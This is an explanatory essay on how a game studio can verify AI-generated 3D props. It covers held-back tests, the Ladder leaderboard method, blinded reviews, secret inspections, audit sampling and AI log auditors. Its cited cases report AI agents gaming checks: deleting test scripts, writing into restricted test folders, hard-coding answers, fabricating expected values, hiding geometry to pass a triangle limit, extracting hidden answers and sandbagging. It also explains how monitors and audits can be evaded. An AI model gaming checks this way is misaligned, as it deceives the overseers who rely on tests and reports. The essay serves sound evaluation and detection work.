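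*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing a held-back test doesn't prove gaming, because a genuine attempt can also fail on an unusual case. The studio can refuse the lantern either way, but it needs to know why the lantern failed before deciding what to repair. Agents may also expect hidden tests, and an agent that guesses one correctly can prepare for it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists reasoning about hidden tests among the gaming behaviours in software repair.

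### How a held-back set wears out

Every result that reaches the generator, or the people who adjust it, reveals something about the held-back set. Suppose the studio tries twenty versions of its modelling prompt on the same 100 held-back requests, and every version really succeeds 70% of the time. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the twenty will score about 79%. The studio will probably choose that version and expect it to keep scoring 79%, although nobody has looked at the checks.

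Someone who wants to exploit the scores can do much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which participants repeatedly submit predictions of hidden labels and see a score each time. Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no labels and a participant submits 100 lists of random guesses. About half the lists score above 50% by luck. The participant keeps those lists and uses their majority vote as the prediction for each label. Each kept list matches the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. It will score about 61% on the 400 labels and 50% on any others.

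The false gain from k submissions scored on n labels grows in proportion to √(k/n). When Blum and Hardt ran this attack on 4,000 labels, using the scoring method of the competition site Kaggle, it produced a heavily biased score.

### The Ladder method

Their remedy is to publish less. The organiser chooses a step size η and does the following for each submission:

1. Calculate its error on the held-back set.
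2. If the error is below the best published error by more than η, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best error again.

With a step of 2 percentage points, a participant might see this:

| Submission | Actual error on the held-back set | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 27.4% | 28% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 28% |
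| 5 | 25.1% | 26% |

Somebody who submits random variations will nearly always get the same number back and learn very little from it.

Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the damage. After t submissions, the probability that the published error differs from the true error of the best submission by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

The term with n is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the held-back set grows. The other main term depends on how many histories of published errors are possible. The published error can fall only about 1/η times, so a list of when it fell, and to what values, contains everything the participant has learned. With the best choice of η, the total error after k submissions is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Extra submissions therefore add little error, whereas under Kaggle's method the error can grow with √k. No method can reduce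 the error below the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee is weak at a studio's scale. With ε and η both at 5 points, the formula requires about 40,000 held-back examples to be 95% sure of an error of at most 10 points after 100 submissions. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a participant with several accounts weakens the protection, because the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to a studio that runs ten agents with separate scores and lets them share results.

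Blum and Hardt also give a practical version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of test examples and s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose a new version of the generator succeeds on 12 of 100 requests where the old one failed, and fails on 8 where the old one succeeded. It is 4 points better, but s/√n is about 4.5 points, so the studio keeps the old score.

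This version has less theory behind it but stayed accurate under the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. The method therefore did little harm there, but there had been little overfitting in the competition, so the test couldn't show much benefit either.

The Ladder protects a sample from overuse, but it can't correct a bad choice of what to measure. If none of the held-back checks cover the handle, the studio will get an accurate estimate of a score that doesn't reflect the handle's quality.

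### Testing by use

A reviewer can also test the artefact by using it. *The Check Becomes the Spec*, a programmer's essay on the experiment by Ma and colleagues, recommends importing a library as a stranger would, from the finished package rather than the agent's own demo page. A reviewer testing the lantern would place the exported file in the barn next to a human-sized figure, bend the handle, swap the glass and see whether the game slows down.

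It helps to settle in advance how the artefact will be used. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, specifies each task's goal, how to launch the result and which files to deliver. It prescribes no reference version and defines success by what the delivered agent does on concrete cases. A studio could similarly publish the file format and the game engine without revealing which handle the reviewer will bend or how far.

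In a 2026 comparison, researchers built the same stylised fantasy tavern twice, once by hand in Blender and once with AI-generated models:

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass production time | 716 minutes | 238 minutes |
| Objects | 123 | 103 |
| Triangles | 293,828 | 32,781,505 |
| Triangles per object | 2,389 | 318,267 |

A triangle limit would have caught the last figure. Other faults appeared when the researchers worked with the models. Objects cut into each other during placement, and when the researchers tried to reduce the triangle count, the textures got worse. The obvious way to meet a limit would therefore have caused damage that the count doesn't measure. The researchers tested only one scene, and the eight hours saved were on the first pass, before any repairs. They concluded that the generators were most useful for early prototypes and rough props.

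Testing by use takes several minutes per lantern and finds only the faults that the use happens to expose. The result also depends on who sets up the test. Some of the agents that Ma and colleagues studied built demos that bypassed the library, so a reviewer who tried only the demo would have found nothing wrong.

### Picking the weakest from a line-up

A reviewer who knows that a lantern is AI-generated may judge it more harshly, and one who built the generator may judge it more kindly. A blinded line-up avoids both biases. The reviewer sees five lanterns, four of them known to be good, and picks the weakest without knowing where any came from. If the generated lantern is as good as the others, the reviewer should pick it one time in five. The Blender project's four reference models could have served in such a test.

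A single pick means very little, because one lantern has to come last even if all five are excellent. The table gives the number of picks that would happen by luck less than 5% of the time, and the chance of reaching that number if the generated lanterns are weaker.

| Line-ups | Picks needed | Chance of this by luck | Chance if the true rate is 40% | Chance if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
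| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 37% | 83% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 58% | 98% |
| 30 | 11 | 2.6% | 71% | over 99% |
| 40 | 13 | 4.3% | 87% | over 99% |

Ten line-ups are enough to detect a generator whose work stands out badly, but the studio needs about forty to detect one whose lanterns come last twice as often as expected. Each line-up should contain a different generated lantern, because a reviewer who keeps seeing the same one will recognise it.

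A result close to chance is weaker evidence than it looks. If the reviewer picks the generated lantern in 8 of 40 line-ups, which is the one in five expected by chance, the true rate could still be between about 10% and 35%. One poor reference can also hide a problem by attracting most of the picks, so the studio should record how often each reference comes last and replace any that stands out.

Blinding fails if something other than quality identifies the source. The five lanterns in each line-up need the same lighting, camera and background, and neutral file names. After the review, the reviewer can guess which lantern in each line-up was generated. Being right much more than a fifth of the time suggests that the blinding failed, although very bad generated lanterns would also be easy to pick out.

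### Who may change what

None of this helps if the generator can edit the gate. Agents in *EvilGenie* could change or delete the test files, and Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six cases. All six solutions were correct, and the researchers think it was tidying up, but nobody can rerun a test that has been deleted. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that acknowledged a restriction on the test folder and then wrote a file there anyway.

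So the studio should enforce the separation with file permissions. The generator writes lanterns to one folder, and the gate uses a copy of the checks, thresholds and exemptions that the generator's account can't change. Exemptions are easy to forget, but they need the same protection because an agent that can add its lantern to the list of exempt models can bypass the checks without changing them.

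The main drawback is that an honest agent can't correct a faulty check. In *EvilGenie*, nine problems had unfair tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, compared with one of the 145 fair problems. An agent therefore needs a way to report an impossible check, and a person has to read the reports.

The reviewer should also work without the generator's account of what it did. In *Show HN*, htdt describes Godogen, a tool that turns a written prompt into a game for the Godot engine. One AI agent writes the code, and a separate model, Gemini Flash, receives only screenshots from the running game and a reference image to compare them with. According to htdt, Gemini Flash catches floating objects, surfaces that flicker because they occupy the same place, and plants set out in a grid when they should look natural. In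 the reviewer's instructions, *visual qa* (2026), htdt writes that its job is "to find problems, not confirm things look fine".

The reviews cost almost nothing, and htdt estimates that a complete game like the snowboarding demo costs $5 to $8. On the project page, *Godogen*, htdt warns that a run can take several hours. There are no figures for how many faults the reviewer catches or misses.

Readers who watched the demo video found a different kind of fault. One thought that the car in the racing game followed a set path and that the snowboarding game had no score or consequences for crashing. The demos were unpolished results of single runs, so nobody should have expected finished games. But the reviewer receives frames half a second apart, which can't show whether the player's controls do anything. The tool also generates the reference image, so any mistake in that image becomes part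 of the standard.

### When to keep an inspection secret

Suppose a lantern has ten qualities that matter, and the inspector has time to check three. Each fault the inspector finds adds 40 minutes to the agent's work, and each quality the agent neglects saves it 10 minutes. If the agent knows which three qualities the inspector will check, it does those properly and neglects the other seven. If the inspector picks the three at random and keeps them secret, neglecting a quality adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes on average. That is more than the 10 minutes saved, so the agent does all ten properly.

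Suppose neglecting a quality saves the agent 15 minutes instead of 10. That is more than the expected loss of 12 minutes, so the agent neglects all ten qualities under a secret inspection. It would still attend to three if the inspection were announced.

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) argues that police should keep the locations of speed traps secret if there are many traps, or if the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding. Children who find learning hard learn more when they know what the exam covers, whereas a vaguer exam suits advanced students. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), gives the general rule of concentrating incentives on those who find the task hard. By this reasoning, a studio should tell a weak generator exactly what it will inspect and tell a strong one much less.

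Varying the intensity of inspection can also help. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional periods of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy. In the 15-minute case, deterrence requires checking more than 37.5% of the qualities, so the inspector must check at least four. An inspector with time to check an average of three per lantern could check four on three-quarters of the lanterns and none on the rest. If the agent knows when a crackdown is on, it does honest work on 75% of the lanterns, compared with none under a steady rate of three.

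These arguments assume that the agent responds to expected penalties. Drivers know about fines, but an agent with no memory of earlier jobs can learn about inspections only from its instructions or its training. If the studio inspects in secret, it still finds the bad lanterns but gives the agent no reason to take more care.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, summarise a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which an employer keeps secret how much each measure counts towards rewards. Suppose a good lantern takes five hours of work on its shape and five on its layout, and the studio tosses a coin to decide which one to check. An agent that does both spends ten hours and always passes. An agent that does only one spends five hours and passes half the time. If the studio discards refused lanterns, the second agent needs two attempts on average, so the shortcut saves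 no time on average and adds risk. But if the agent can resubmit the same lantern for another toss, the shortcut takes only five hours. A refused lantern should therefore face both checks when it returns.

Truong and colleagues ask whether secrecy can make a developer work on qualities that the evaluator doesn't even know about. They prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that omits something important, no scoring rule can guarantee the best result. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by performing well, on average, across everything that it believes might come up. The loss compared with the ideal is at most

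4B × (distance between what matters and what the developer expects),

where B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on a task. The distance runs from 0, when what matters and what the developer expects are the same, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. A generator that expects a test of how the handle bends should prepare for it, even if the studio never thought of one.

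A score from one task is very noisy, but using more tasks per round reveals the private set faster. After t rounds with k tasks each, drawn from N possible tasks, the loss is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 400 possible tasks and 4 per round, the fraction kt/(kt + N) reaches 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 per round, it reaches 44% after 10 rounds.

Truong and colleagues propose to keep changing the tasks in response to user complaints and audits. The evidence comes from simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to a knowledge test. The loss kept growing when the evaluator made no corrections, but peaked and then fell when the evaluator did. No real developer took part, and the theory depends on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily audit a private test.

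### Making the count matter less

The studio can also reduce what the generator gains from a good count. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The worker chooses the efforts t that maximise

α·μ(t) − C(t),

where μ(t) is the measured results, α the pay for each and C(t) the cost of the effort. Raising the pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those are to measure, the weaker the pay for the measured task should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even though the employer has a good measure of part of the work.

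The closest equivalent to a fixed wage for a generator is to use the triangle count to flag lanterns for inspection but not to accept them. A fixed wage works only if people do decent work for other reasons, and this arrangement works only if the generator makes reasonable lanterns without pressure from the gate. A model trained on human work may do so, but the studio would have to test that.

Holmström and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs by how easy they are to measure. One agent could compress the textures and name the parts under strict numerical limits. Another could shape the lantern, and people would judge the result. Their model concerns workers who bear risk and want pay, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy, but the advice doesn't depend much on those details.

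### What an honest generator still needs to know

Secrecy also deprives an honest generator of useful guidance. The agents that Ma and colleagues left without tests built real libraries, but each lacked dozens of behaviours. *The Check Becomes the Spec* addresses this by recommending that a studio hide only some of its checks. The agent can still use the visible checks to improve its work, and the studio can use the hidden ones to judge how far to trust the visible results.

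Hidden checks are fair only if the brief states every requirement. The studio can write "the handle must bend without tearing" in the brief and withhold the angle it will test. If the brief doesn't mention bending, good lanterns will fail the hidden check for a reason their maker couldn't have known, as in the software tasks that Aggarwal's judges flagged.

The right share of checks to hold back is unclear. The 30% used in *EvilGenie* is a convenient starting point, but the paper does not compare it with other shares. When a held-back check keeps catching the same fault, the studio should move it to the visible set, where it can help the generator, and write a new held-back check to replace it.

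### A plan for 1,000 props

Suppose the studio needs 1,000 props, delivered in ten batches of 100. The timings here are assumptions, and a studio should replace them with its own after the first batch.

The generator has the full brief and the visible checks, and it may retry each prop five times. It then submits the whole batch, and the held-back checks run once, from a folder it can't read or change. A reviewer looks at the rejected props to separate bad work from false rejections. Another reviewer picks ten of the accepted props at random and tries them in the game, without seeing the generator's report. These ten are picked after submission, so nobody can prepare them specially. Four more props from each batch go into blinded line-ups, which gives forty over the job. After each batch, somebody retires one held-back check and writes and tests a replacement.

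| Work | Amount | Minutes each | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible checks | 1,000 props | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting props that held-back checks refused | 150 props | 2 | 5 |
| Trying props in the game | 100 props | 6 | 10 |
| Blinded line-ups | 40 line-ups | 3 | 2 |
| Replacing held-back checks | 10 checks | 60 | 10 |
| Total | | | 27 |

Trying every prop in the game would take 100 hours. Replacing the checks takes more than a third of the 27 hours and is the easiest item to cut when the studio is busy. Without it, though, the studio would test later batches with checks that earlier results had already revealed.

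If three of the ten props in a trial have loose handles, the reviewer should check the rest of the batch for loose handles before accepting any of it. The generator receives the requirement in words, such as "every handle must touch the body on both sides", but not the code of the check that found the fault. The studio should compare new versions of the generator on a fixed set of held-back requests, and change the published score only if an improvement exceeds s/√n.

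Even with this plan, about 900 of the props will go into the game without anybody having tried them there first.

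## Measuring how many passed artefacts are bad

The gate's pass rate can't show how many of those 900 untried props are bad. It depends both on how good the props are and on how easily bad ones get through, and a generator that learns to game the gate raises it. Suppose a generator makes 600 good lanterns and 400 bad ones, then finds a trick that gets more of the bad ones accepted:

| | Before the trick | After the trick |
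|---|---|---|
| Good lanterns accepted, out of 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Bad lanterns accepted, out of 400 | 40 | 280 |
| Pass rate | 61% | 85% |
| Bad share of accepted lanterns | 7% | 33% |

Agents with nearly equal pass counts can also differ in how many of those passes are bad. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recorded 22 passes for Anthropic's Opus, 1 of them reached without doing the work, and 21 for OpenAI's GPT-Sol, 10 of them reached that way. Across all runs, passed or not, agents that skipped the work usually did so by fabrication, giving the expected value although it had not appeared in anything they had run or read.

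### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the bad share, a reviewer judges a random sample of the accepted lanterns against the brief, without seeing the gate's report.

If a share p of the accepted lanterns is bad, a random sample of n contains no bad ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that a clean sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 lanterns that is about 1%. If more than 1% were bad, a sample of 300 would contain at least one bad lantern over 95% of the time. The same reasoning gives upper limits when the reviewer does find some:

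| Bad lanterns found | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 9.5% | up to 3.0% | up to 1.0% |
| 1 | up to 14.9% | up to 4.7% | up to 1.6% |
| 5 | up to 31.9% | up to 10.2% | up to 3.5% |

If all 100 props tested in the game were good, as many as 28 of the other 900 could still be bad. This estimate assumes that the share of bad props was the same in all ten batches. If ten props from a single batch are all good, up to 26% of that batch could still be bad. Each new version of the generator requires a new sample.

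The limits also depend on how many bad lanterns the reviewer notices. If the reviewer misses half of them, the upper limit doubles, so it is worth slipping in a few known-bad lanterns to see how many the reviewer catches.

Gaming often clusters, so a sample can be less informative than its size suggests. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which introduces an AI model for workplace agents, describes an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four cases of gaming, all from repeated runs of one task. That is about 0.1% of runs, but a different set of tasks might have included no faulty tasks, or ten. Buntz reports that in METR's 2025 tests, models gamed every run of certain tasks whose scoring function they could see. If the studio's 300 lanterns come from only 20 requests, and lanterns from the same request tend to be good or bad together, the sample may be little more informative than 20 lanterns from separate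 requests. Finding no bad lanterns in a sample of 20 is still consistent with up to 14% of passed lanterns being bad.

Some lanterns will get no verdict, perhaps because the file won't open. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* counts such cases first as all clean, then as all gamed, which gives a range. For Google's Gemini, the paper's percentages fit 25 gamed runs, 44 clean ones and 28 without a verdict, so the gamed share is between 25.8% and 54.6%. Leaving out the 28 gives 36.2%, which would be right only if they were gamed at the same rate as the rest.

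Auditing more can reduce the total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) studies systems that decide payment-fraud cases automatically once audits have shown that this is safe enough. On one dataset, auditing 5% of the automatic decisions left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases. Auditing 10% lowered this to 23.2%, presumably because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

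### Auditing the refused lanterns

Inspecting a random sample of refused lanterns gives an estimate of how many were good. Measuring how well the gate works requires both this sample and the audit of accepted lanterns.

Suppose the gate accepts 850 lanterns and rejects 150. A reviewer finds 5 bad ones in a sample of 100 accepted lanterns, which suggests about 42 among the 850. The reviewer also checks all 150 rejected lanterns and finds 30 good ones. The gate has rejected 30 of about 838 good lanterns, or 3.6%, and passed about 42 of 162 bad ones, or 26%. If the share of accepted lanterns that are bad were at its upper limit of 10.2%, the gate would have passed 42% of the bad ones.

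False rejections can look negligible as a share of all outputs. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that a Llama model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry answers, so the program reading them couldn't extract a value. In 17 of the 25, the model had stated the correct value elsewhere in the text. Those 17 were 2% of all the answers but 68% of the ones missing the required line.

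### Warning signs

Audits take time, so the studio needs cheaper signs of when to do an extra one. Each of these also has an innocent explanation.

*Values crowded just inside a limit.* To measure how strongly results gather at a floor, count the lanterns in two equally wide bands, such as 5,000–5,099 and 5,100–5,199 triangles. Suppose the lower band has 24 lanterns and the upper has 10. If each lantern were equally likely to fall in either band, the lower one would get 24 or more of the 34 about 1% of the time. But crowding can have a harmless cause, since the brief may have told the generator to aim for 5,000 or, near a ceiling, a careful artist may have used the whole triangle budget. Comparing the lanterns in the two bands by eye should show whether those nearer the limit are worse.

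*A widening gap between visible and held-back results.* Among lanterns that passed every visible check, suppose 8 of 100 failed a held-back check in the second batch and 18 of 100 in the sixth. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.047,

so the rise of 10 points is just over two standard errors. The later requests may have been harder, or a newly written held-back check may be stricter than the one it replaced. The comparison should therefore use similar requests and only checks that ran on both batches.

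An honest failure can also have a visible score above its held-back score. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could tell such failures from attempts to exploit a check, and the more capable monitor did so better. If the only honest work a monitor is shown is successful, it may be detecting failure rather than exploitation.

Suppose a judge model's average score rises from 6.8 to 7.9 between two versions of the generator, while the average human rating rises from 6.1 to 6.2. With 40 lanterns per version and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the human ratings, the real change in the human average could be anything from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of about 0.8. Raters may also have become stricter as the lanterns improved. Including older lanterns in each rating session, without identifying them as old, shows whether the raters' standards have changed.

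The work log can also help identify gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and counted how often they provisionally accepted a change that had the best visible score so far. When runs by the same model on the same type of task were compared, the gaming run had more of these acceptances than the honest run about 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An honest agent that makes steady progress also accepts many changes, so the count is better for choosing which logs to read first than for proving that a run gamed the task.

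### What to do with gamed runs in the total

Once the studio has identified gamed work, its success rate depends heavily on how it counts that work. Suppose 100 requests produce 40 good lanterns, 30 ordinary failures and 30 gamed lanterns. The table shows the resulting success rate beside METR's (2026) June estimate of the *50% time horizon* for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.

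| Gamed runs count as | The studio's success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 70% | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under that rule. Counting cheating as success gives an estimate of nearly seven working weeks. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so success on that task is weak evidence of its ability to do weeks of work.

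Discarding the gamed runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

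A gamed lantern is a failure for the studio because it can't go into the game. But 40% may understate what the generator could do if no shortcut were available. Reporting all three counts lets readers work out the figure they need.

### AI auditors and false alarms

An agent's log can be far too long for anyone to read. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, it had about 1,300 logs and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that one of these models often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading.

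OpenTools' November news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* said that auditors detected about 98% of reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. It appears to be based on a pilot study from October. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had five models read agent logs that METR had collected and labelled. When set to flag 5% of harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

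In its own tests on these logs, METR (2025) found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% at the same false-alarm rate. METR also expects 6% of the labels in one part of the collection to be wrong, so a measured false-alarm rate of 5% is uncertain.

Suppose an auditor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reads the logs of 10,000 artefacts, of which 1%, or 100, are gamed. It catches 98 of them and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 honest ones. Only about one alert in six is real. The proportion depends on how common gaming is:

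| Gamed artefacts | Real alerts | False alerts | Real share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 60% | 5,880 | 200 | 97% |

The ratio of 3,000 to 2,000 would arise from these rates if about 3.3% of the logs contained gaming.

Published rates cover almost the whole range of the table. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates measured by the security company Gray Swan, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% to 78% on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test and 11% on CheatBench, so a studio can't use either figure in place of its own rate. The Center's researchers had earlier noticed that an agent might fake a 3D rendering with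 an image generator, which matters to any studio that accepts pictures as proof.

Even with false alarms, the auditor saves a lot of work. Checking 593 alerts at five minutes each takes about 49 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 artefacts.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If c is the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the estimate is

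gamed share = (share of logs with an alert − f) / (c − f).

With 593 alerts, this correctly gives 1%. But if f is really 4% instead of 5%, the same alerts imply a rate of 2%, and if f is 6%, the estimate is below zero. When the true rate is 10%, a one-point error in f moves the estimate only to about 9% or 11%. So the method works well when gaming is common and poorly when it is rare, as the studio hopes it is.

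Measuring f well requires many honest logs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested its detector by planting correct answers in runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs where nothing supported the planted answer, and 2 of 45 where the agent's code had written it. The second result is a false alert rate of 4.4%, but with only 45 runs, the true rate could be as high as 13%, which would mean around 1,300 false alerts in the example.

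The studio should therefore also check a random sample of the 9,407 logs without alerts. If a sample of 300 contains no gaming, up to about 90 gamed artefacts could still remain among the 9,407, almost as many as the auditor caught.

A second auditor can reduce false alarms only if it judges independently, so it should not see the first one's alert. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed work by a chain of agents and was free to report no defect. After one agent had raised a false alarm about clean work, the auditor named a culprit in 62.6% of cases, compared with 40.4% for work that was defective.

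Fewer alerts over time may not mean less gaming. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which more frequent audits deter some agents, but those that still break the rules hide it more thoroughly. This is theory, not measurement, but it is a good reason to store logs where the agent can't change them.

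### What buyers did

All these methods rely on somebody's judgment of an artefact. Evidence from outside the pipeline, such as whether people buy a model, doesn't depend on the studio's reviewers.

CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) covers sales on the company's online marketplace from June 2025 to May 2026. AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. Based on the last two figures, the average purchase of an AI-generated model brought in about 42% as much revenue as the average purchase of any other model. In a survey of buyers, 20% had tried AI-generated models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing and 5% said they worked well.

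AI's share of purchases is lower than its share of uploads partly because many purchases were probably of models that predate AI generators. The marketplace has been running since 2011 and, according to Fortune (2026), has more than two million models for sale. Over the year, AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5%, proportionally faster than its share of uploads, which rose from about 14.8% to 24.1%.

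CGTrader takes the figures as a sign that buyers have little trust in AI generation. That may be right, but sales also depend on price and on which models buyers are shown. In 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*, the company's chief executive says it prioritises models by commercial performance, buyers' ratings and other signs of quality. A model that sells badly may then become harder to find and sell even less. This ranking also weakens the company's finding that quality ratings are the best single predictor of a model's earnings, because a high rating may make a model more visible as well as reflect its quality.

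Buyers also choose from previews, before they have tried to bend the model's handle. Someone who wants an AI-made lantern can generate one without paying a seller. Sellers can raise sales by improving the pictures and keywords instead of the mesh, so a measure based on sales could be gamed too.

A studio that makes props for its own game has no sales figures for each prop, but it can record which ones artists later repaired or replaced, and how long that took. Artists may not notice every bad prop, such as a lantern in a dark corner, so a low repair count is weaker evidence of quality than a random sample in which no bad props were found.

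### When an audit finds gaming

Suppose a reviewer finds a dense sphere hidden inside the fuel tank of a lantern model. The lantern passed a gate that had been in use for months, so models that passed earlier may contain the same trick. The studio should write a test for enclosed geometry, confirm that it catches this lantern, and run it on every model that has passed since the minimum triangle count was introduced. If only a person can recognise the fault, the studio can check a random sample from each earlier batch, then check every model in any batch whose sample contains the fault.

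Gamed lanterns must be removed from any training data as well as from the example folders. *Occamy-1.0* warns that selecting runs by pass rate can turn gamed runs into examples of good work.

Whether to repair or retire the check depends on how well it still separates good work from bad. Suppose reviewers examine 100 lanterns that failed only the triangle floor and find 60 bad ones, compared with 10 in 100 among those that passed. The floor is then useful, and the studio should repair it by excluding hidden triangles from the count. If reviewers instead find 11 bad ones among the rejected lanterns, a rejected lantern is hardly more likely to be bad than one that passed, and repairing the floor would mostly preserve its false rejections. The studio can then retire the floor and use the triangle count only to flag lanterns for inspection.

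A fault confined to one request, like the single faulty task in the *Occamy-1.0* audit, needs a smaller repair. After any of these changes, the old and new pass rates come from different gates, so the studio should not plot them as one trend. It also needs a new random sample before it again reports the share of passed artefacts that are bad.
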